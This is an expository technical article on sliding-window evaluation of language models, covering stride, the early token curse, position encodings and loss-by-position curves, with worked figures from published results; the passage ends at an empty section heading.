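# Sliding-window evaluation of language models trained on short or staged contexts

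## What are the training length, the evaluation window and the stride?

Sliding-window evaluation measures how well a language model predicts a text that is too long for it to process at once. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Test texts, such as a collection of encyclopedia articles, are often too long, so the tester feeds them to the model in pieces. The position of the cuts determines how much earlier text the model can use for each prediction, so two testers who cut the same text differently will usually report different scores for the same model.

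### Predicting the next token and scoring the prediction

If each word and the full stop are one token each, the sentence "The cat sat on the mat and slept." has nine tokens. A model predicts "cat" after "The", "sat" after "The cat", and so on until it predicts the full stop after all eight words, which makes eight predictions. In a causal, or left-to-right, model, each prediction may depend only on the tokens before the one being predicted.

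Most language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer uses attention to move information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other's key and dividing by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum of the values goes into the token's new representation. Causal masking sets the score to minus infinity wherever the key comes after the query. Softmax turns that score into a weight of zero, so a token's representation contains nothing from later tokens. Since no prediction has access to its own answer, a single forward pass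 (one run of the network) over eight tokens yields all eight predictions.

The loss on one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "sat" a probability of 1/4, the loss is about 1.39; a certain and correct prediction has a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all N predictions:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p )

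A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave each of the eight correct tokens a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four candidates each time.

Perplexity has a drawback, which is that it depends on how the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) does its cutting. Measured with base-two logarithms, a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, so the eight predictions cost 16 bits. The text they cover, from the space before "cat" to the full stop, is 30 bytes long, which comes to 0.53 bits per byte. Now suppose another tokenizer splits "slept" in two, and a model with that tokenizer also needs 16 bits for the whole text. It makes nine predictions instead of eight, so its perplexity is only about 3.4, though it predicts the text no better. Its bits per byte are still 0.53. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*,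 give the conversion:

bits per byte = average loss / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

They concern an open contest to train very small language models. The contest needed the tokenizer-free measure because some entries had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, at about 2.4 bytes per token, and others had one of 8,192, at about 3.7 bytes per token.

### Two ways to move through a text

The training length, T, is the length in tokens of the longest sequence the model trained on. Papers often call it L. The evaluation window, W, is the number of tokens the model receives in one forward pass at test time. W often equals T, but it doesn't have to. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) point out that the functions in a transformer layer do not depend on input length, so the model can usually run on a window longer than T, though it may not predict well there.

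A prediction's position k is the number of tokens the model has as context, counted from the start of the window. For example, the prediction of "sat" from "The cat" is at position 2. The last positions, which have the longest context, form the window edge.

Suppose W is 4. The quickest way to test the model on the example is non-overlapping evaluation. The tester cuts the text into "The cat sat on" and "the mat and slept", runs the model on each piece separately, and scores all the predictions. This takes two passes. But in the second piece the model has to predict "mat" from "the" alone, because "sat on" is in the first piece.

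Sliding-window evaluation avoids this by letting the windows overlap. The tester chooses a stride, S, the number of tokens by which the window advances after each pass. The first pass is the same as before, and all its predictions count. In every later pass, only the last S predictions count, and the tokens before them serve as context. With S = 1, the second window is "cat sat on the", and only the prediction of "mat" counts, now made from four words instead of one. Press and colleagues illustrate this case with eight words and a window of four, which takes five passes. A stride of 2 takes three passes. The table gives the number of visible tokens for each prediction.

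| Last token seen | Token to predict | Non-overlapping | Sliding, S = 2 | Sliding, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | sat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| sat | on | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| on | the | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| the | mat | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| mat | and | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| and | slept | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| slept | full stop | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Forward passes | | 2 | 3 | 5 |

After the first pass, then, the scored positions run from W − S + 1 to W. Non-overlapping evaluation is the limiting case S = W, in which every position from 1 to W counts equally and the average prediction has (W + 1)/2 tokens to go on. (Some sources count one token fewer. They give the minimum context as W − S, usually because their code never scores the first token of a window.)

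A word's position changes from one window to the next. With S = 1, "mat" is the fourth token of the third window, the third token of the fourth and the second token of the fifth. The network recomputes its representation each time, so on a long text the sliding window needs about W/S times as many passes as non-overlapping evaluation. In the contest that Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe, a window of 1,024 tokens with a stride of 64 required 16 times as many passes.

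### The early token curse

In non-overlapping evaluation, the first tokens of each piece have little text before them, so their loss is higher. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) named this the early token curse in *Shortformer*. The share of predictions it affects depends on the length of the pieces. About 94% of tokens have more than 64 predecessors when pieces are 1,024 tokens long, but only about 50% do when pieces are 128 tokens long. This is because the first 64 positions make up a smaller share of a longer piece.

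Non-overlapping scores are hard to compare across window lengths because the share of predictions with little context changes with the length. Doubling W from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens halves the share of predictions with 100 tokens of context or fewer, from 10% to 5%. The average loss would fall even if the model made no use of tokens more than 1,000 positions back. A better score on longer windows may therefore mean that the model uses long contexts, or only that fewer of its predictions have short ones, and the average alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

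The remedy came from Baevski and Auli (2018), whose *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* used WikiText-103, a benchmark of about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. For their main result, they evaluated in blocks of up to 3,072 tokens, using the first 2,560 only as context and scoring the last 512 (W = 3,072 and S = 512 in the notation above). They scored every token of the test text, including those at the beginning. They chose this method because, when they compared models trained on blocks of 512, 2,048 and 3,072 tokens, each reached a lower perplexity when it had context before the scored tokens. The model with the shortest training blocks improved most, from 20.51 to 19.03.

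Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, also gives a theoretical reason to use a sliding window. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. No model with a limited window can compute that product exactly, but a sliding window comes closer than separate pieces do because it cuts off less of the history at most steps. By 2021, according to *Train Short, Test Long*, almost all models with published results on WikiText-103 used the method. Few testers use a stride of 1, though. In the *Shortformer* experiments, the evaluation of a 3,072-token model ran at about 14,700 tokens per second without overlap, 2,500 with a stride of 512 and 5 with a stride of 1. The two strides gave the same perplexity.

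### Sliding-window attention is something else

Sliding-window evaluation is easily confused with sliding-window attention, which is a fixed part of a model's design in which each layer attends only to the most recent w tokens. Information can still travel further than w tokens, because each layer takes as input representations that the layer below has already mixed. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) gives the reach after l layers as about l × w tokens. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) derives the exact maximum as l × (w − 1) steps back, if the w tokens include the current one. With w = 4 and two layers, the representation of "slept" can contain information from "cat", six tokens earlier, because the second layer attends to "the", whose first-layer representation already drew on "cat".

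A sliding-window evaluation carries no information from one pass to the next. Each pass starts again from the tokens alone, so a word outside the window cannot influence the prediction, however many layers the model has. A tester can run a sliding-window evaluation on a model with or without sliding-window attention.

### How order enters the model

Attention without a mask ignores token order. Shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged, as Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers*. Such a layer treats "cat sat on mat" and "mat sat on cat" as the same collection of words. Transformers therefore usually have a position encoding, a rule that supplies information about order. The numbering restarts at the beginning of each window, so the rule uses a token's place in the window, not its place in the text.

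The oldest rules attach a position to each token separately. Sinusoidal encoding, the choice of Vaswani and colleagues, adds a fixed vector to the token's embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the bottom of the network). For position k and embedding dimension d, the vector consists of pairs

sin( k / 10000^(2i/d) ), cos( k / 10000^(2i/d) )

for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first pairs oscillate quickly and distinguish neighbouring positions, while the last change very slowly and mark position on a larger scale. Vaswani and colleagues preferred this to the alternative partly because they hoped it would carry over to sequences longer than those in training. The alternative, learned encoding, also adds a vector to the embedding but takes it from a table with one trainable row per position. The table has a last row, so the model cannot accept a longer window at all.

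Other rules act inside attention, on the relative distance between the token that attends and the token it attends to. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair, as a point in the plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. The r-th pair (counting from zero) turns by kθ at position k, where θ = 10000^(−2r/d) and d is now the dimension of the query. In the dot product of a query at position m with a key at position n, the two rotations partly cancel and only the angle (n − m)θ remains, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens.

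The T5 bias, which *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes, is simpler. It adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on the distance alone. Each attention head (one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer) has 32 such numbers. They cover ranges of distance that widen up to 128 tokens, and all distances beyond 128 share a single number. ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", is the method that *Train Short, Test Long* proposed. It learns nothing about position: it subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to the distance,

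score = q · k − a × distance

where q and k here stand for the query and key vectors and the slope a is a constant for each head. In a model with eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256, so some heads concentrate on the last few tokens and others look much further back.

A causal transformer can also work without any position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest was barely worse than the same model with learned encodings (a perplexity of 13.10 against 13.05). They then trained small separate networks to predict each token's position from its representation in a given layer. The predictions were no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle of the network they were about as good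 as those for the model with learned encodings. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask is responsible, since the first token can attend to one token and the second to two, so a network that can estimate this count can estimate the position. Consistent with this, a model they trained to fill in missing words, with no causal mask, failed almost completely without a position encoding, with a perplexity of 147 against about 4 for the versions that had one.

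Training on sequences of at most T tokens covers only positions 1 to T. A sliding window with a short stride takes nearly all of its score from positions close to W, the end of the window, so the scored positions may differ from those on which the model trained.

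## At which positions in its window does a model predict well?

A sliding-window score comes mostly from the window edge, so to interpret one a tester needs to know how the model's loss varies with position. The loss-by-position curve, l(k), gives the average loss on predictions made from exactly k tokens:

l(k) = −(1/M) · Σ ln p_j(k)

M is the number of test sequences, and p_j(k) is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token at position k of sequence j. The exponential of l(k) is the perplexity at that position.

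### Measuring the curve

This curve differs from a plot of ordinary perplexity against window length, though the two are easy to confuse. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, warn that perplexity can keep falling with window length after this curve has gone flat, because the early token curse weakens as the window grows. If a model has an average loss of 3.0 over the first 1,000 positions and a loss of 2.5 at every later position, its perplexity is 20.1 over 1,000 positions, 15.6 over 2,000 and 13.8 over 4,000.

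Test collections usually mix short and long documents, which can distort the curve of average loss by position. Suppose half the documents are 500-token news items and half are novels, and the model's loss is 2.5 everywhere in the news items and 3.0 everywhere in the novels. The curve will stay at 2.75 until about position 500 and then jump to 3.0, because only novels are left. Within each kind of document, the model predicts equally well at every position, but the curve looks like that of a model that fails at late positions. If the novels were easier to predict than the news items, the curve would drop instead, which could hide a real failure.

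In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) use only long documents, so the same documents contribute at every position. They take 10,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and score 2,048 or 4,096 positions in each, depending on the model. However, a late position in the window is still a late position in the document, and the opening of a web page may be harder to predict than its middle for reasons unrelated to context.

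*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) uses a stricter method, keeping the predicted token the same and changing only the number of tokens before it. The loss on a token usually changed gradually as its context grew. Large changes were rare and often came when an informative word entered the context, such as "owl" or "swoop" before "birds".

The tester also needs enough samples at each position, because losses vary widely from token to token. If their standard deviation is 3, an average over 256 sequences has a standard error of 3/√256, or about 0.19, which makes perplexity uncertain by about 20%. With 10,000 sequences the standard error is 0.03. Most testers also average over neighbouring positions. Lin and colleagues use a moving average of 101 positions, while Kapl and colleagues group positions into bins that double in width (3–4, 5–8, 9–16 and so on).

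Such bins suit the start of the curve, where the loss changes quickly, but they are too coarse at the end of the window. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the last bin runs from position 2,049 to position 4,096. If the loss on the final 100 positions were 0.5 too high, the average for that bin would rise by only 0.024.

### The usual shape within the training length

Within the training length, the loss normally falls steeply over the first positions and then more and more slowly, so the last position should have the lowest loss. The lowest average loss any predictor could reach from n tokens is the conditional entropy of the next token, H_n. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, H_n cannot increase with n. This holds if the text has the same statistics throughout, because a predictor with more context can always ignore the extra tokens.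 The paper also makes the stronger assumption that H_n falls as a power of n towards a floor.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that trained transformers predicted later tokens in a 1,024-token window better than earlier ones, with loss falling as a power law in position. Larger models did better at every position except the first. The advantage of late positions developed gradually during training, because the models learned short-range patterns before long-range ones.

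The same experiments included models trained on sequences of only 8 tokens. Even fairly small ones predicted the earliest tokens better than the largest models trained on 1,024-token sequences, because they could devote all their capacity to those tokens. A model's loss at a position therefore depends partly on how much of its training concerned that position, even when the task is the same.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, fitted a curve over a longer range. They continued the training of Meta's Llama 2 models on sequences of 16,384 or 32,768 tokens and found that the validation loss at context length c, up to 32,768 tokens, followed

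L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ

where α, β and γ are constants for each model and γ is the floor. For the model with 70 billion parameters, 2^(−β) is about 0.7, which makes β about 0.51. Each doubling of the context thus removes about 30% of the loss that remains above the floor. If 0.20 remains at 4,096 tokens, 0.14 will remain at 8,192 and 0.07 at 32,768. Larger models had a larger β, so they gained proportionally more from each doubling.

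A formula of this kind gives the same shape whether L(c) is the loss at position c or the average over a window of c tokens. In the second case, c · L(c) is the total loss in the window, and its derivative is approximately the loss at the last position:

l(c) = (1 − β) · (α/c)^β + γ

The exponent is unchanged, but when β is near 0.5, the loss at the last position is only about half as far above the floor as the average loss is.

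*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a sliding window to measure the gain from distant context. It scores six books, each longer than 64,000 tokens, with three long-context models. The books come from PG-19, a collection of Project Gutenberg texts. Each prediction uses up to K preceding tokens. The table gives the average losses.

| Context K | Yi-6B-200K | YaRN-7B-128K | LongLoRA-7B-100K |
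|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 2.105 | 1.944 | 2.084 |
| 4k | 2.078 | 1.918 | 2.051 |
| 8k | 2.055 | 1.896 | 2.022 |
| 16k | 2.037 | 1.880 | 2.001 |
| 32k | 2.024 | 1.867 | 1.985 |
| 64k | 2.015 | 1.859 | 1.976 |

Hu and colleagues label these figures perplexity, but their formula has no exponential, so they are losses. A loss of 2.105 is a perplexity of about 8.2. Every doubling lowered every model's loss, and each gain was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times the one before, broadly in line with Xiong and colleagues' 0.7. By the last doubling, the gain was below 0.01.

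These small averages combine many increases and decreases for individual tokens. When the context grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, Yi gave a higher probability to 52.6% of the tokens and a lower one to 43.7%. From 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the shares were 39.8% and 35.4%. The probabilities of the remaining tokens did not change. Nouns and adjectives gained most, and a token tended to gain more if the added text repeated the phrase containing it. Hu and colleagues also found that the models became more confident with longer context, even when their top prediction was wrong, and suggest that this overconfidence may explain part of the fall in loss.

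If the loss stops falling well before the end of the window, the model is probably making little use of the most distant tokens. Lin and colleagues trained models of 760 million parameters on sequences of 16,384 tokens. The transformers' loss kept falling to the end of the sequence. They also trained three recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory of fixed size. Their loss curves all began to flatten at around 5,000 tokens and were level after 10,000.

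The slope also depends on the text. In *L²M* (2025), models with a training length of 4,096 tokens also had a falling loss on PG-19, which the paper attributes to the declining entropy of the text. The experiments included synthetic data with a known entropy, so the excess loss could be measured separately. Differences between models were easier to see in the excess loss than in the raw loss.

The curves of two models may also cross. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer of 3 billion parameters with a "depth-grown" one, which starts training with few layers and adds more by duplicating existing ones. The grown model was worse at early positions, especially the first eight, but matched the ordinary model at about position 1,000 and was better after that. It was also better on average over the whole window, so a tester who looked only at the average would miss that it was worse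 for short texts.

Some researchers summarise the curve by subtracting the loss at late positions from the loss at early ones. Kapl and colleagues do this with the average losses over positions 40–60 and 490–510. They caution that the difference can grow because early predictions got worse, even if late ones did not improve, so they also report the two averages separately.

### When the loss rises towards the edge

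The argument that the last position should be best applies to an ideal predictor, and a trained model may fall short of one by different amounts at different positions. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, divide the loss accordingly. In the notation used here,

l(k) = H_k + D_k

where D_k is the extra loss from the difference between the model's predictions and the best possible predictions from the same k tokens. H_k falls as k grows. Shi and colleagues argue that D_k rises, since a longer context is a more complicated thing to model. The curve reaches its lowest point where one more token of context adds as much to D_k as it takes away from H_k.

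At late positions, a small increase in D_k is enough to make the loss curve rise. In the table above, doubling the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens lowered the loss by only about 0.03. If the entropy fell by about the same amount but D_k were 0.05 higher at position 4,000 than at position 2,000, the loss would be about 0.02 higher at the later position. The curve would then be high at the start, lowest somewhere in the interior and higher again at the edge. The loss is high at the start because the model lacks context, which no amount of training can supply, whereas it rises at the edge because the model handles the context it has badly.

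Shi and colleagues tested their account by training small transformers with different context lengths on 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text. Each amount of data had a best context length, beyond which validation loss rose, and this length increased with the amount of data. This is indirect evidence about the window edge, because it compares separate models rather than positions within one window. They found no such rise with the much better trained Llama 3.1 models, whose loss closely followed a constant plus a negative power of the context length.

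The clearest examples of rising loss come from windows longer than the training length. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) reports that models with rotary position embedding and a training length of 2,048 tokens can reach a perplexity above 1,000 on longer windows, about as bad as an untrained model. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), Llama-2-7B, which has a training length of 4,096, had a perplexity of over 100 at 8,192 tokens on an arithmetic task.

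The length at which perplexity begins to rise seems to depend more on the training length than on small changes to the model. *Beyond Real* (2025) compares rotary embedding with a variant, RoPE++, in models of 376 million and 776 million parameters trained on short contexts. Perplexity began to rise at the same length with both, but it rose more slowly with RoPE++.

If the loss starts to rise soon after T, a model predicts best near T, wherever T falls in the window. That position is about halfway along the window when W is twice T, and about a quarter of the way along when W is four times T.

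The lowest point can also lie inside the training length if few training sequences were long enough to reach the late positions. Suppose 90% of the sequences had 512 tokens and 10% had 2,048. All of them trained the model at position 500, but only one in ten trained it at position 2,000. D_k could then start to rise well before T. Whether it does depends on how much training the late positions received in total and how well the model carries over what it learned at earlier ones. The claim about the centre is generally false for a model trained thoroughly on full-length sequences and evaluated with a window no longer than T. The transformers of Lin and colleagues, for example, had their lowest loss at the end of the training length.

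### Recurrent models beyond the training length

Recurrent models are a useful comparison because they can process text of any length and usually have no position encoding. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, measured perplexity at each position for three generations of Mamba, a family of recurrent models, all with a training length of 2,048.

Kamber and Parhi tested on the validation part of the Pile, a large, varied text collection whose median document has only 438 tokens. They shuffled the documents, joined them with an end-of-text token after each, and cut the result into 256 sequences of 131,072 tokens, 64 times the training length. To reduce noise at early positions, they added 4,096 separate sequences of 8,192 tokens. Each point on their curves is therefore an average over 4,352 predictions below position 8,192 and only 256 beyond it, with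 no smoothing.

Joining shuffled documents also avoids the distortion from mixed lengths, since long and short documents can appear anywhere in a sequence. But most of the context at a late position then comes from unrelated documents, which would help even an ideal model very little. A flat curve beyond T is therefore expected with such data, and only a rise indicates a failure.

Both sizes of Mamba-1 and all four sizes of Mamba-2 predicted worse beyond position 2,048. The perplexity of both Mamba-1 models and the 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 model grew by orders of magnitude. Perplexity rose much less for the four sizes of Mamba-3. On the 256 long sequences, their average perplexity was 8% to 12% higher over positions 65,536 to 131,071 than over positions 1,024 to 2,047. Kamber and Parhi consider 256 sequences too few to confidently distinguish an increase of that size from noise.

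Mamba-3's perplexities are not directly comparable with those of the older models, because it used a different tokenizer and trained on different data, which did not include the Pile. The change in its perplexity from early to late positions is still informative. The results for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 mean that position encodings cannot be the only cause of failure beyond the training length.

### The position of the information is a separate matter

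"Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2024) reports that language models answer questions less accurately when the relevant passage is in the middle of the input than when it is near the beginning or the end. This finding need not contradict the usual loss-by-position curve, because it concerns the position of the information the model needs rather than the position of the token it predicts. In a typical test of this kind, the question is at the end of the input and the answer follows it, so the position of the prediction hardly changes when the passage moves.

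Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, examined how this effect depends on input length. They tested six open models, with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, on four sets of 100 short problems. Each problem had one question that only required finding a stated fact and another that required combining several facts. They put the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of a longer irrelevant text and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of the model's context window.

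Accuracy was lowest for relevant text in the middle of the input only when the input filled no more than about half the window. With longer inputs, accuracy at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below. Accuracy at the end stayed higher, so the models did better the closer the relevant text was to the end. Veseli and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found the lowest accuracy in the middle had used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that didn't had used about 100,000.

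Neither pattern implies that l(k) is high or low in the middle of the window. Each l(k) is an average over many predictions. Some depend on a word in the previous sentence, and others on a name thousands of tokens earlier. A model can therefore have its lowest average loss at the last position and still do badly there on the few predictions that depend on distant text.

A model's average perplexity can also improve while its predictions on the most important tokens remain poor. In the arithmetic experiment in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, position interpolation reduced Llama-2-7B's perplexity at 16,384 tokens from over 100 to 15.38. But its perplexity on the answer tokens alone was still about 16, which is worse than the 10 it would have scored by guessing uniformly among the ten digits.

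## How does sliding-window evaluation expose a weak window edge?

Anyone who has the loss-by-position curve, l(k), can calculate both the non-overlapping and the sliding-window score from it, because both are averages of the curve over different positions. For non-overlapping evaluation, the average loss is

N(W) = (1/W) · Σ l(k), with k running from 1 to W

For sliding-window evaluation, it is

E(W, S) = (1/S) · Σ l(k), with k running from W − S + 1 to W

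The second formula omits the first pass, which accounts for only about 0.5% of the predictions when the text has 200,000 tokens and the window holds 1,024. Papers usually report perplexities, exp(N) and exp(E).

With a stride of 1, E equals l(W), so a tester who repeats this evaluation with several window lengths measures the curve directly, one point at a time.

Both formulas assume that l(k) does not depend on window length. This holds for a causal model if its position encoding treats position k the same way in every window. Some methods for extending the window break this condition.

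### How much of the score comes from beyond the training length

If W is greater than T, positions T + 1 to W are untrained. They make up (W − T)/W of the non-overlapping score and (W − T)/S of the sliding score, capped at 1. The table gives these shares for T = 512 and W = 1,024.

| Stride | Scored positions | Share beyond position 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 only | 100% |
| 64 | 961–1,024 | 100% |
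| 256 | 769–1,024 | 100% |
| 512 | 513–1,024 | 100% |
| 768 | 257–1,024 | 67% |
| 1,024 (non-overlapping) | 1–1,024 | 50% |

Every stride up to 512 scores only positions beyond T, but the results may differ between strides. If the loss keeps rising after position 512, a stride of 1 gives the highest loss, and a stride of 512 gives the average over all the untrained positions.

The stride matters more when W is only slightly longer than T. With T = 512 and W = 576, 11% of the tokens scored in non-overlapping evaluation are beyond position 512. A stride of 512 raises that share to only 12.5%, while a stride of 64 raises it to 100%.

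The same reasoning applies to a weak edge inside the training length. Suppose W is 1,024 and the loss on the last 64 positions is 0.5 too high. The non-overlapping loss rises by only 0.03, and the resulting 3% or so increase in perplexity is easy to miss. In a sliding evaluation with S = 64, the loss rises by the full 0.5 and perplexity by 65%. With S = 512, the loss rises by 0.06, so a sliding window with a long stride can hide a narrow fault almost as well as non-overlapping evaluation.

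### Why the two scores can move in opposite directions

When the window grows by one token, the non-overlapping loss changes by

N(W + 1) − N(W) = [l(W + 1) − N(W)] / (W + 1)

The average loss falls whenever the loss at the new position is below the average so far. Because of the early token curse, that average is well above the loss at position T. The loss can therefore rise beyond T while the average continues to fall.

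Suppose N(512) is 3.00, l(512) is 2.88, and the loss is 2.93 at every later position. Doubling the window to 1,024 lowers the non-overlapping loss to 2.965, so perplexity improves from 20.1 to 19.4. But the S = 1 loss rises from 2.88 to 2.93, and its perplexity worsens from 17.8 to 18.7.

The definition of N also gives a way to estimate the late loss when a paper reports only non-overlapping scores:

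average loss over positions T + 1 to W = [W · N(W) − T · N(T)] / (W − T)

If W is twice T, this is just 2 · N(2T) − N(T).

### Matched lengths: the 2020 results

The simplest comparison sets W equal to T. For *Shortformer*, Press and colleagues trained the same 16-layer transformer, with sinusoidal encoding, on WikiText-103 at eight sequence lengths. Every model trained for 205 epochs with 9,216 tokens per batch. They scored each model both ways at its own training length. The last column of the table is the difference between the two losses, N(W) − l(W).

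| T = W | Non-overlapping perplexity | Sliding perplexity, S = 1 | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35.37 | 24.98 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 28.03 | 21.47 | 0.27 |
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 | 0.19 |
| 256 | 21.45 | 18.86 | 0.13 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 | 0.06 |
| 1,536 | 19.05 | 18.14 | 0.05 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 | 0.04 |

The 3,072-token model beats the 1,024-token model by 0.46 perplexity in non-overlapping evaluation. With a stride of S = 1, the lead shrinks to 0.05, so about nine-tenths of the original lead came from making fewer predictions with short context. The remaining 0.05 is negligible, because the 3,072-token model's perplexity has a standard deviation of 0.24. Press and colleagues conclude that raising the minimum context matters more than raising the maximum.

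The long model's edge is only mildly weak. At its last position, it has three times as much text as the 1,024-token model but predicts hardly any better. The test text may be part of the reason. WikiText-103 articles average about 3,600 tokens, so if they are joined in a single stream, a 3,072-token window will often reach back into an unrelated article.

Evaluating at a second stride shows whether the curve is level near the edge. The 3,072-token model had the same perplexity at strides of 512 and 1, so its loss at the last position equalled its average over the last 512. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press et al., 2021) reports similar results for models trained at this length. Reducing S from 512 to 1 changed perplexity from 17.95 to 18.03 with sinusoidal encoding, from 17.37 to 17.41 with the T5 bias and from 16.97 to 16.96 with ALiBi.

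In a newer result, from the contest that Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed, switching to a sliding window with S = 64 at W = T = 1,024 lowered the score by 0.032 bits per byte without any change to the model. At 2.4 bytes per token, that is a loss difference of about 0.05, close to the 0.06 for the 1,024-token model in the table.

At W = T, non-overlapping evaluation weights all positions equally, as training on full-length sequences does. Sliding-window evaluation differs from training because it puts nearly all the weight on the window's edge. This conflicts with the explanation given by Paudel and Sheshappanavar, who blame the higher non-overlapping score on a mismatch between evaluation and training.

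### Beyond the training length: the 2021 results

*Train Short, Test Long* used both methods on windows longer than T. Press and colleagues kept the architecture and data from 2020 and varied the position encoding. The table shows their results for models with T = 512, except for the last column, which is an estimate from the two non-overlapping scores using the formula above.

| Encoding | Non-overlapping, W = 512 | Non-overlapping, W = 1,012 | Sliding (S = 1), W = 512 | Sliding (S = 1), W = 1,024 | Estimated perplexity, positions 513–1,012 |
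|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 20.05 | 43.54 | 18.35 | 204.42 | 96 |
| Rotary | 20.07 | 21.37 | not reported | not reported | 22.8 |
| T5 bias | 19.65 | 18.79 | 17.92 | 18.51 | 17.9 |
| ALiBi | 19.73 | 18.73 | 17.98 | 17.92 | 17.8 |

The sinusoidal model fails on both scores, but to very different degrees. Its non-overlapping perplexity roughly doubles, while its S = 1 perplexity is 11 times as high as before. The non-overlapping score is lower because about half of it still comes from positions 1 to 512, where the model works normally. The logarithms of 20.05 and 43.54 are 2.998 and 3.774, so the average loss beyond position 512 is

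(1,012 × 3.774 − 512 × 2.998) / 500 ≈ 4.57

which is a perplexity of about 96.

This is only an estimate, because changing the window length moves every cut in the text, so the first 512 positions of the longer pieces hold different tokens from those in the shorter pieces. The error is probably small. ALiBi's non-overlapping score is 18.73 at W = 1,012 and 18.81 at W = 1,024, even though its curve is almost flat there. A shift of that size would change the 96 by about 1%.

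The estimate is well below the S = 1 score of 204 because it averages over 500 positions, and the model predicts the earlier ones better. The non-overlapping scores at intermediate window lengths give a separate estimate for each hundred positions. Perplexity is about 24 over positions 513–612, 79 over the next hundred, and then 142, 181 and 173. The small drop at the end may be noise, since the calculation magnifies errors when the range is narrow.

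Close to T, the non-overlapping score hides the start of the failure. The sinusoidal model's score improved from 20.05 at W = 512 to 19.91 at W = 532 and was still 19.95 at W = 572. The rotary model's best score was 19.79, at W = 712. Its estimated perplexity on positions 513 to 712 is about 19.1, which lowers the score because it is below the average of 20.07 for shorter windows. The other three models had S = 1 perplexities of about 18 at position 512. If the rotary model was similar, its predictions were already worse beyond T while its score improved.

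### The reversal

With the T5 bias, the non-overlapping perplexity improved from 19.65 to 18.79 when the window grew from 512 to 1,012 tokens, but the S = 1 perplexity worsened from 17.92 to 18.51 when the window grew from 512 to 1,024 tokens.

Both results are correct. If the tester must cut the text into separate pieces, this model does better with longer pieces, because fewer of its predictions have little context. But if the model has 1,024 tokens of context for one prediction, it does better on average when the tester discards the earliest 512 tokens.

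The non-overlapping score is also slow to show how quickly the T5 model deteriorates. The score was lowest, at 18.77, with a window of 1,112 tokens, and at 1,512 tokens it was 18.91, still better than at the training length. The table gives the S = 1 perplexities for longer windows. Each is the exponential of l(W), so each row is a coarse loss-by-position curve without the early positions.

| Encoding and T | W = 512 | W = 1,024 | W = 1,536 | W = 2,048 | W = 3,072 |
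|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal, 512 | 18.35 | 204.42 | 264.74 | 306.19 | 360.12 |
| T5 bias, 512 | 17.92 | 18.51 | 20.36 | 22.62 | 30.77 |
| ALiBi, 512 | 17.98 | 17.92 | 18.20 | 18.28 | 18.30 |
| Sinusoidal, 1,024 | – | 18.05 | 206.55 | 302.60 | 393.71 |
| T5 bias, 1,024 | – | 17.65 | 17.87 | 18.51 | 20.66 |
| ALiBi, 1,024 | – | 17.46 | 17.47 | 17.62 | 17.92 |

The T5 model with T = 1,024 shows the reversal too. Its non-overlapping score improved from 18.80 at W = 1,024 to 18.42 at W = 1,524, while its S = 1 score worsened from 17.65 to 17.87 at W = 1,536.

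### Longer context or fewer short ones?

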